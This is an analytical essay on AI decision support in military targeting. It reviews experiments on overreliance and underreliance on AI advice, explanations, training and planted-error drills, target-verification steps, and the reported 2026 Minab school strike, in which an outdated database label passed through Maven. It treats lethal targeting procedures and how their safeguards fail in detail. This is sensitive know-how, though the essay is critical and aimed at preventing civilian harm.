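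In another scenario, a chat assistant tells an operator whether a vehicle is an eligible target under the rules of engagement. It rules out one vehicle because a school is nearby. Later it reports that a hostile convoy has become a valid target, and the operator verifies and approves the target. The authors suggest that a language model could power part of this assistant, though they acknowledge that such models are hard to interpret. If a language model were used, the reasons given in the chat would have the fidelity problems that Young and others measured.

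### Does explainability reduce accuracy?

DARPA's programme started from the assumption that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that puts deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, at the explainable end. They label the graph "notional", meaning it doesn't plot measurements.

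In some of the programme's own results, explanation techniques improved accuracy. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used one to check whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of visual evidence as in training, and corrected the classifier's answer if it wasn't. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on images of aircraft and from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds. The gains were small, and the classifier was still a deep network that nobody could read directly. The results show that explanation methods can help improve a model, but not that a simple model would have done as well.

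Whether explaining a model lowers its accuracy depends on how the explanation is made. A heat map or a Shapley calculation leaves the model unchanged, so it can't make the model less accurate, but it takes computing time and may not faithfully show how the model reached its output. Replacing the model with a readable one avoids the fidelity problem but may lower accuracy. Some designs fall between these two approaches, such as the concept bottleneck models that *xAI-CV* lists. These models must first identify features that people chose, such as wheels or a tube, and then derive the label from those features. An analyst could see that the model had detected a tube, recognize it as a pipe, and reject the label.

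How much accuracy a readable model gives up also depends on the type of data. Deep networks far outperform decision trees on raw images, so an army that insisted on a readable launcher detector would probably miss more launchers. For tables of meaningful facts, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Scores for people usually start from such facts, including calls, contacts and changes of address. A short list of factors with published weights might therefore rate the man with the phone about as accurately as an opaque model, and an analyst could check every point in his score. An army that prefers the opaque model should have to show that it is more accurate.

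## Whether explanations and training improve human judgement

An analyst reviewing a flagged launcher can accept a wrong flag, which is overreliance, or reject a correct one, which is underreliance. Researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and underreliance as the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Automation bias leads to overreliance, while algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software even when it does better than the alternatives, leads to underreliance.

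*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude that people report, from reliance, behaviour that researchers can observe. An officer may distrust a system and still follow its recommendation because he has no other information. Explanations that raise trust help only if people also get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

### How more trust can lower accuracy

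Suppose software answers 100 yes-or-no questions of the form "is this a launcher?" and gets 80 right. An operator reviews every answer and accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so he is correct in 76 + 6 = 82 cases. The developers then add explanations, which he finds convincing. He now accepts 79 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so he is correct in 79 + 2 = 81 cases.

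| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 5% | about 1% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 81% |

With the explanations, he accepts 97 answers instead of 90 and would probably report more trust in a survey, but his score has dropped by a point. He catches only 2 of the software's 20 mistakes, down from 6. If all 20 mistakes were lorries flagged as launchers, the explanations have led him to accept four more lorries as launchers.

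The same calculation works for any system. If a is the software's accuracy, u is underreliance and o is overreliance, the share of correct decisions is:

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

The operator improves on the software only if he corrects more mistakes than he introduces. Without explanations he corrected 6 and introduced 4, so he beat the software by two points. If the developers raised the software's accuracy to 95 percent and he kept correcting and introducing mistakes at the same rates, then in 100 cases he would correct 1.5 mistakes on average and introduce nearly 5. He would score about 92 percent, worse than the software alone. A commander might still want him there if she cares more about catching false flags than about losing correct ones.

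### What civilian experiments found

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, made the pattern in the example well known. They asked crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as the workers. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was more accurate than its users, so anything that made people agree with it more also raised their scores. The study found that advice could raise the combined score above what people or the AI achieved alone, but that explanations added nothing to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

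Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an AI's answers easier to check. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, an explanation made little difference to overreliance because people could check the answer themselves. In hard mazes, a highlighted route reduced it because following the route took much less effort than solving the maze. The benefit depended on how hard the explanation was to read. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. These results suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

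Both findings have held up reasonably well with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a model's answers to factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

Pooled results give little reason to expect a general benefit. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Adding explanations made no significant difference. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the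 AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better, which is consistent with the formula for a reviewer with fixed habits.

Among 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Interventions to improve it, including explanations, helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts don't show how large the effects were. Twenty of the studies used novices, and the most common settings were education and business.

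The maze result is probably the most useful for targeting, because it suggests asking how easily an officer can check each kind of explanation. An analyst can quickly compare a heat map with the image, or a summary with the intercepted call it cites, if she has the clearance and knows the language. A bar chart of Shapley values is much harder to check, because nothing in the satellite image shows whether the bars are right.

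### West Point cadets and the public

There is much less evidence about military personnel. Three recent experiments, in the United States, Australia and Israel, used military participants. Only the Israeli experiment tested explanations, while the other two tested advice without them.

The American study reuses a task that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first ran in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. They reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while people with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This automation bias levelled off among those who knew most.

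Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After they answered, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. They were told whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, but not why it had chosen that answer.

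In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The intervals don't overlap. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right.

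Even the higher figures understate overreliance as defined above, because they include only people who changed their answer to match wrong advice. They leave out people who had already made the same mistake and kept their answer after the AI agreed.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. This conclusion looks unreliable because the count apparently includes cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change. If only about half of the rounds had correct advice, 44.4 percent of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants who didn't switch may have been confident in their own answer rather than distrustful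 of the system.

The gap in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say their design can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point, and they took the survey three years after the public, when ChatGPT had already made AI familiar. They also came from one country, while the public came from nine.

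The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 percent right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of it. Once they had accounted for the other differences, their index of AI knowledge and experience didn't predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that learning about AI made the cadets more careful.

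Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The public responded about equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group. Officers may therefore take a system's test record into account if they are shown it. Doing so did not help the cadets in this experiment, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of what they said about its testing.

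### Australian officers and AI labels

In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales tested trainee officers on decisions to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds, with 54 and 27 participants. Each participant played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. A person appeared with a rifle, a camera, a gun or a phone, and the participant either clicked the mouse to fire or let the clip run out. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong.

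The labels had no statistically significant effect in the first round. The team suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need them, so they darkened and blurred it for the second. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss the same 81 participants in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They think people who are confident in what they see may give a label no real weight, so both the hopes and the fears about such software may be premature.

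That is a plausible reading of the clear footage, but 27 people are too few to establish the same for blurred footage. For a uniformed person with a rifle in the blurred clips, the researchers' model estimates the chance of a correct decision at 87 percent with a wrong label, 90 percent with a correct one and 70 percent with none. The difference between a wrong label and no label would matter a great deal if it were real, but the experiment couldn't distinguish it from chance.

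The results for the camera, which had an unusual shape, are more troubling. In the clear clips, the model's estimate of correct decisions fell from 94 percent when a uniformed person carried a rifle to 32 percent when he carried the camera, which means participants would shoot him about two times in three. A label could prevent this kind of mistake, but correct labels did not measurably improve decisions.

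Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants hesitated to shoot. They report that, in the clear clips, participants were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have fired. These figures are hard to reconcile with the results for the camera. They would fit much better if 96.1 percent were the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9 percent the share of decisions to fire that were right. On that reading, participants were too quick to shoot, since almost a third of their decisions to fire were wrong.

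### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes a close replica of a real targeting system and two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the comparison, in which participants assess target intelligence that comes from either an AI or human analysts.

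Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises the results in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias. He thinks legal scholars have assumed this bias so often that the assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom, and he warns against reading too much into one study.

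The result is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence about overreliance, because it compares recommendations from two sources, not right recommendations with wrong ones. If officers approved 60 percent of the bad strikes recommended by an AI and 70 percent of those recommended by human analysts, they would show no preference for the machine but would still approve most of the bad strikes.

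The finding on explanations has the same limitation. According to the abstract, explainable features reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But if detail makes people approve more AI recommendations, as it did for the operator in the worked example, their judgement improves only if most of the extra approvals are correct. Many strike decisions also have no agreed right answer, because they depend on whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Researchers can record whether officers approve such a strike, but they can't easily determine whether the officers were right to do so.

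A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes the explanations shown to participants as three points of source data attached to each strike scenario. If so, the experiment tested the effect of showing evidence about the target more than the effect of explaining how the model had used it. That would fit the civilian results, in which sources helped people more than a model's reasons did.

Another commenter cited reports that officers using Lavender approved targets in about 20 seconds, and asked whether participants had behaved more carefully because researchers were watching. The experiment can't rule that out. The quick approvals may also reflect orders rather than automation bias. If an army has told its officers to adopt a list, they may approve names quickly whatever they think of the software. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that instruct staff to trust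 an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual officers wouldn't correct such a procedure.

### Training

Under the Political Declaration on military AI, states should train personnel well enough to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. None of the three military experiments tested a training course. The West Point comparison is consistent with a benefit from training, but the survey of 9,000 adults suggests that a little training could be risky. If people who know a little about AI rely on it most, a short introductory course could make some officers overconfident.

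The content of the course probably matters more than its length. A course built from the system's own test results could show an analyst its typical mistakes, such as confusing launchers with pipe lorries, along with the conditions that cause them and the evidence that reveals them. General lessons about neural networks won't teach her this. She would also need to be good at recognising objects in images herself. The cadets who could recognise an aircraft without help were able to compare the advice with their own judgement, and an analyst who has stopped looking at unmarked images may gradually lose that ability.

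An army could easily find out whether such a course works by training a randomly chosen half of a class before a test and the other half afterwards, then comparing how many wrong and right recommendations each half accepts. The West Point team surveyed students on a compulsory course, and a group like that would suit this comparison.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to redesign the interface rather than train the user. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer without thinking about it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal so that it had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to see it. Together, these designs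 reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A headquarters that chose its software based on user ratings could therefore reject the safest version, and officers under pressure might ask for such features to be switched off. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped others.

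Participants in the West Point experiment had to answer before they received advice, which may partly explain the low rates of automation bias. In a system like Maven, the software marks the object before the analyst has looked at the image, so the same cadets might accept more wrong flags.

For the launcher, a forced judgement would be simple to arrange. The analyst would look at the unmarked image and record what she thinks the object is before seeing the software's label. Doing this for every detection would take time and remove much of the reason for having a detector. The staff could reserve it for objects about to be nominated as targets, or hide the label from a second analyst.

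Having an officer make her own judgement before she sees the software's is much harder when the software scores people. If it has rated a man on thousands of phone records, she can't form an opinion by glancing at them. She could read the intercepted calls before she sees the score, but only if they are available and she can understand them. If she has nothing to judge except the score, she would be guessing if she had to answer first.

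### Drills with planted errors

Officers can also practise on a system whose mistakes the trainers know. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, tested this kind of training with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training later checked more of the information behind its diagnoses than those who had only been told it could fail. This is direct evidence that experiencing errors changes people's behaviour, though the sample was small and checking more doesn't guarantee catching the mistake.

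Planted errors should help when real ones are rare, because people tend to miss things they seldom encounter. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports address this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. A targeting staff could similarly receive false nominations among the real ones, such as a lorry carrying pipes that has been labelled as a launcher, or a man whose file rests on one bad translation.

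The drill should also contain correct nominations, because otherwise an officer could catch every planted error by rejecting every nomination. Trainers could then measure both overreliance and underreliance for the staff and the software together. A perfect score on a few dozen planted errors wouldn't rule out a substantial failure rate, and it wouldn't show how well they catch kinds of error that nobody planted.

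Planting errors in live operations would be riskier than planting them in exercises. A false nomination must never reach a weapon, so somebody has to withdraw it in time, even if an exhausted officer approves it at once. Officers might also start to dismiss strange but genuine nominations as drills. An exercise avoids both problems but is less realistic.

Some armed forces may already train commanders to recognise when an AI system is behaving oddly. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, proposes simulations for this purpose, alongside procedures that encourage critical use. It asserts, without providing measurements, that the Israeli military has such safeguards. An army that runs these simulations could, without revealing how the software works, publish the share of planted errors its officers caught.

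### What hypothetical tasks cannot show

No lives depended on the answers in any of these experiments. The West Point cadets earned a little course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not they answered well. Real consequences might make officers more careful. Shereshevsky cites research suggesting that people become more reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. But real consequences could also make officers more likely to defer to a machine. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer partly because it spares them guilt if the decision turns out badly. A survey about imaginary strikes can't show which tendency would be stronger in a headquarters at war.

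Stress can lead to underreliance too. Kahn and colleagues write that the *Vincennes*'s combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as civilian and that the crew rejected this, whereas Wood blames the crew's overconfidence in the system. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. This misreading of accurate data fits neither account neatly. A calm test with no danger to participants is unlikely to reproduce that kind of mistake.

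Some of the experiments imposed a time limit, but a 7-second timer on an aircraft silhouette differs from hours of work through a growing queue. Participants finished the West Point survey in a median of 12 minutes, while an analyst may review detections from the same system for months. Over that time, she may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the West Point and Australian experiments, about half of the advice or labels were wrong, so the results may underestimate how often people would accept the rare mistakes of a good system.

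The experiments also tested only whether participants followed wrong advice. The West Point design gave them no chance to overlook something because the software hadn't flagged it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that, in a simulated flight task, students with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students with no aid did. In targeting, the equivalent would be missing a family in a house near the launcher because the software hadn't detected them and nobody had looked.

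Targeting staffs work in teams with ranks, but every participant in the West Point and Australian studies decided alone. A second reviewer may catch a mistake, or may assume that the first one checked. A junior analyst may see that a flag is wrong and not want to say so to a colonel. Only a trial with a whole staff could measure these effects. Researchers would use a system that is usually right, plant errors that they can score, and show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the teams. They would then count how many wrong nominations reached the officer who approves strikes and how many right ones the staff rejected.

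## Checking the evidence for each target

In drills, trainers plant mistakes that look like the software's. But software that works as intended can also make a bad nomination if the military's record of the place is wrong. Target verification, which the law requires, is the safeguard against this kind of error. Armed forces divide it into several checks.

### From the database entry to the launch

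Staff verify a moving target such as the missile launcher mainly by looking at it. A building may have been in a target database for decades, so they also have to check whether its entry is still correct. The entry typically gives the building's location, purpose, users and last review date. If a clerk corrected the coordinates last year, the review date may make the entry look recent even though nobody has checked the building's use since 2010.

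Some American targeting data is very old. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times, describes MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical targets there. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026.

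Next, the staff get a fresh image and compare it with the one behind the entry. A two-storey block with a yard could be a barracks or a school, and an analyst who sees only today's picture may find that it fits the label. If she also has a picture from ten years ago, she is much more likely to notice a new wall and a separate gate. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual US practice. People recheck the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. But reviewers who notice nothing never ask for the comparison that could have shown them the change.

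The staff also look for sources that don't derive from the entry, such as intercepted calls, an informant's report, a public map or a business directory. Ten reports that copied the label "naval facility" from one database are one source. If fusion software counts them as ten, the label will look far better supported than it is.

A no-strike list contains places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. It can protect a place only if it includes that place at the correct address. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and US databases still had the embassy at its old address, so checking the target against them did not reveal the mistake. A correct list can also fail if nobody consults it. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan,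 and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without loading the list.

To estimate civilian harm, staff typically work out the area a weapon will affect, identify the civilian buildings inside it and apply standard figures for how many people occupy each kind of building by day and by night. They can then choose a smaller weapon or a different hour. But the estimate counts only civilians, so if the entry describes the target as a barracks, staff will assume that the people inside are fighters and leave them out.

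A legal adviser then considers whether the facts make the building a military objective and whether the expected harm would be excessive. The adviser rarely has his own sources. If the file describes a naval facility with no civilians nearby, his advice can be sound on those facts but wrong about the actual building, unless he asks how old the information is.

US doctrine also allows target vetting, in which officials review any new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. The doctrine describes vetting as an "optional process" that a commander may start once the target list is ready. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

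The last check comes just before the strike. A drone can watch the launcher until the missile arrives, and an officer can call off the attack if a family walks past. When a ship fires a Tomahawk cruise missile at a building hundreds of miles away, the crew has the coordinates but cannot see the building, so someone else has to check it.

### How one wrong record defeats several checks

Suppose a list has 1,000 targets and 20 of the records are out of date. Three reviewers use different sources and make unrelated mistakes, and each checks every target and catches 80 percent of the errors. On average, 20 × 0.2³ = 0.16 wrong targets get through, or about one for every six such lists. If all three reviewers instead consult the same database, the outdated records look normal, so the reviewers catch none of them and all 20 get through. If one of the three compares old and new images instead, that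 reviewer still catches 80 percent, and 4 get through. In this example, one reviewer with a separate source catches more errors than any number of reviewers who use the same database.

Software that ranks targets has the same weakness. Suppose testers have found a program almost perfect at applying a commander's priorities. The commander wants to destroy the enemy's navy first, and the program ranks a school near the top of the list. Its explanation is that the database lists the building as a naval facility and that naval facilities come first. The explanation has complete fidelity, because those were the reasons for the ranking, but the database entry is wrong.

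Improving the model would not correct this. An article in Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the school strike in Iran, and that AI can produce bad results from such data at unprecedented speed and scale. The Belgrade bombing shows that the problem is older than AI, but a program that ranks a thousand records in minutes also removes much of the human handling in which someone might have questioned one of them.

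### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during classes. The school's land had once been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg's longest account of the strike, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg's June report estimated nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students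 and 14 teachers. In March, Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, and the US government hadn't confirmed any figure. The earliest Iranian claims were that most of the dead were schoolgirls, and in every other count well over a hundred of the dead were children.

The US government has confirmed very little about the cause. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign. Centcom declined to confirm that American forces had fired the missile, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports. President Trump has blamed Iran, and in July he said that people might never be able to say what happened. People briefed on the inquiry told the New York Times of a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible,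 and NPR later confirmed that finding. ARY News wrote that the Pentagon had "accepted responsibility", but its article describes only the preliminary finding. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still ongoing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report had not been released by late November, when Banner and Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* (2026) discussed it.

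Some of the evidence doesn't depend on officials. In commercial satellite images, the walls and entrances separating the school from the base appear complete by 2017. The preliminary inquiry dated the barrier and the school's own entrance to 2016, according to ARY News. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

The rest of the story comes mostly from unnamed people. Officials directly involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that it had found many smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. They said they could share only part of what they knew, and outsiders can't check their account against the report.

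According to the June report in the Los Angeles Times, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019 with a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB, and the remarks never reached commanders. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

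The New York Times also reported that targeting officials used imagery seven years out of date. If so, the picture was taken in about 2019, after the painted walls and the pitch appeared. The officials may therefore have had an image of a school, although a poor angle or low resolution could have hidden the signs that it was one. A newer picture might not have helped unless someone compared it with an older one or asked whether the label was still right.

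In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first blow, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The officials said this order shortened the time for finalising targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. The Minab site, still classified as one of the Guard's facilities, was entered into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but people involved in the inquiry said Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes.

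Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times account. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the officials are right, these staff relied on a check that they believed had happened, as well as on advice they could see, like the participants in the laboratory experiments. They couldn't have discovered a mistake from the screen, because a system shows no warning if it has checked for old records and found none, or if it doesn't check at all.

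### The argument over who was at fault

Palantir denies that its software caused the strike. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". In a CBS interview in October, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and that "the likely cause is human error", though he also said people should wait for the final investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (2026) reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain and Europe, had told the BBC that responsibility "always remains with the military organization".

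Former military officials who spoke to Albergotti in March made a similar argument. They blamed the people who compile target lists over many years, who missed the changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti concludes that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

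Much of this is compatible with what the inquiry's officials said. None of them is reported to have claimed that Maven invented the target or misread an image. People mislabelled the site, and staff then expected the software to catch the mistake. Both were human errors, but the second depended on what staff believed about Maven, so the military may still have introduced the software badly or explained its limits poorly. Albergotti's sources also spoke months before Bloomberg reported what Centcom staff expected of Maven.

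His conclusion about AI is only partly convincing. A program could have found the school in a directory, but only if somebody had connected it to the directory and set it to look for discrepancies. Maven combined more than 150 data inputs in February, and the wrong label still passed through it.

According to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Sankar compared AI products in general to cars in the same interview. He said the maker is responsible for defects, while a driver is responsible for steering into a neighbour's house. The Centcom staff were more like a driver who wrongly believes the car will brake by itself. Whether that driver is to blame depends on what the seller, the manual and the instructor told him. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand a tool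 differently from what the contract provides. Palantir employees, some of them former senior officers, work at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. It would be useful to know whether any of them had heard what the staff expected of it.

### The cuts to civilian-harm teams

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because of a misidentification. The Biden administration then built up teams across the Pentagon to prevent civilian harm. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are likely to be there, and develop less dangerous ways to strike it. Their review wasn't mandatory, but officials told Bloomberg it had become routine.

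Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several of them by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the teams in planning and operations, so even a fully staffed team might not have reviewed it.

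One person could not have checked every target. At ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or nearly seven days without sleep. Ten people could split the work and finish in about 17 hours. A single reviewer could have concentrated on targets close to civilians, but she would have had to identify them from the same records that listed the school as a naval facility.

The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. A team that accepted the target as given and only counted the houses around it would probably have missed the error. A team that mapped every school, clinic and market in Minab from public sources would have had a good chance of finding a school at the target's coordinates. The case for the teams therefore depends on their methods as well as their size.

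According to The Straits Times, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has told Congress that the command is working to improve its protection of civilians, and the command held a symposium on the subject with outside experts and allies in October. Discussing best practices is useful, but someone still has to review the targets.

### Which safeguards would have caught the error

A systematic comparison of images had the best chance of identifying the school, because its walls, entrances and pitch had been visible for years and software can compare thousands of sites quickly. The comparison would have had to cover every target, not only those where a reviewer had already noticed something odd. A search of public sources would probably have worked too, since the school operated openly and appeared in business listings.

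The simplest remedy was to link the analyst's tool to the targeting database. The information had been in a government system since 2019. If a remark like this one had automatically blocked the target until someone resolved it, the staff would have had to deal with the question before 28 February. Mistaken remarks would also block some valid targets, and an army would need people to review the blocked targets.

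The no-strike list was much less likely to help. MIDB holds the American no-strike lists as well as the target lists, and former officials told Albergotti that the military would have removed the site from its targets if anyone had identified it as a school. The error that put the building among the targets therefore also left it unprotected. The harm estimate and the legal advice would have failed for the same reason, unless somebody had questioned the age of the record.

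Vetting is harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom vetted targets before the campaign. If the school was among them, the vetting failed. Otherwise, vetting might have brought in newer images, but the earlier reviews of the building give little reason for confidence. Analysts who expect a naval facility may mistake a playground for a parade ground.

By the time of the launch, it was probably too late to check the target. Live video of the site on a school morning could have shown children arriving, but few forces could watch every target when hitting more than 1,000 in a day. Accounts differ on the interval between the two strikes. A Fox News photo caption gives it as about 40 minutes, which might have left time to stop the second strike if anyone had been watching. Witnesses told Drop Site News that the explosions came in quick succession.

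A drill for the whole staff, with a few outdated records planted among the real ones, could have exposed the failure. The trainers would have seen the staff wait for a warning that never came, and learned before a war that the staff expected Maven to flag outdated records. Testing Maven's image detectors would have made no difference, because the failure didn't involve detecting an object.

An audit for bias could have helped indirectly. The Syrian example suggests that records are oldest in places the military has paid little attention to, so outdated labels put civilians there at greater risk. A table of the age of records by country and region would show where that risk is highest, which an audit of a model's training data wouldn't. Commanders could require fresh evidence for any target whose record is older than, say, two years.

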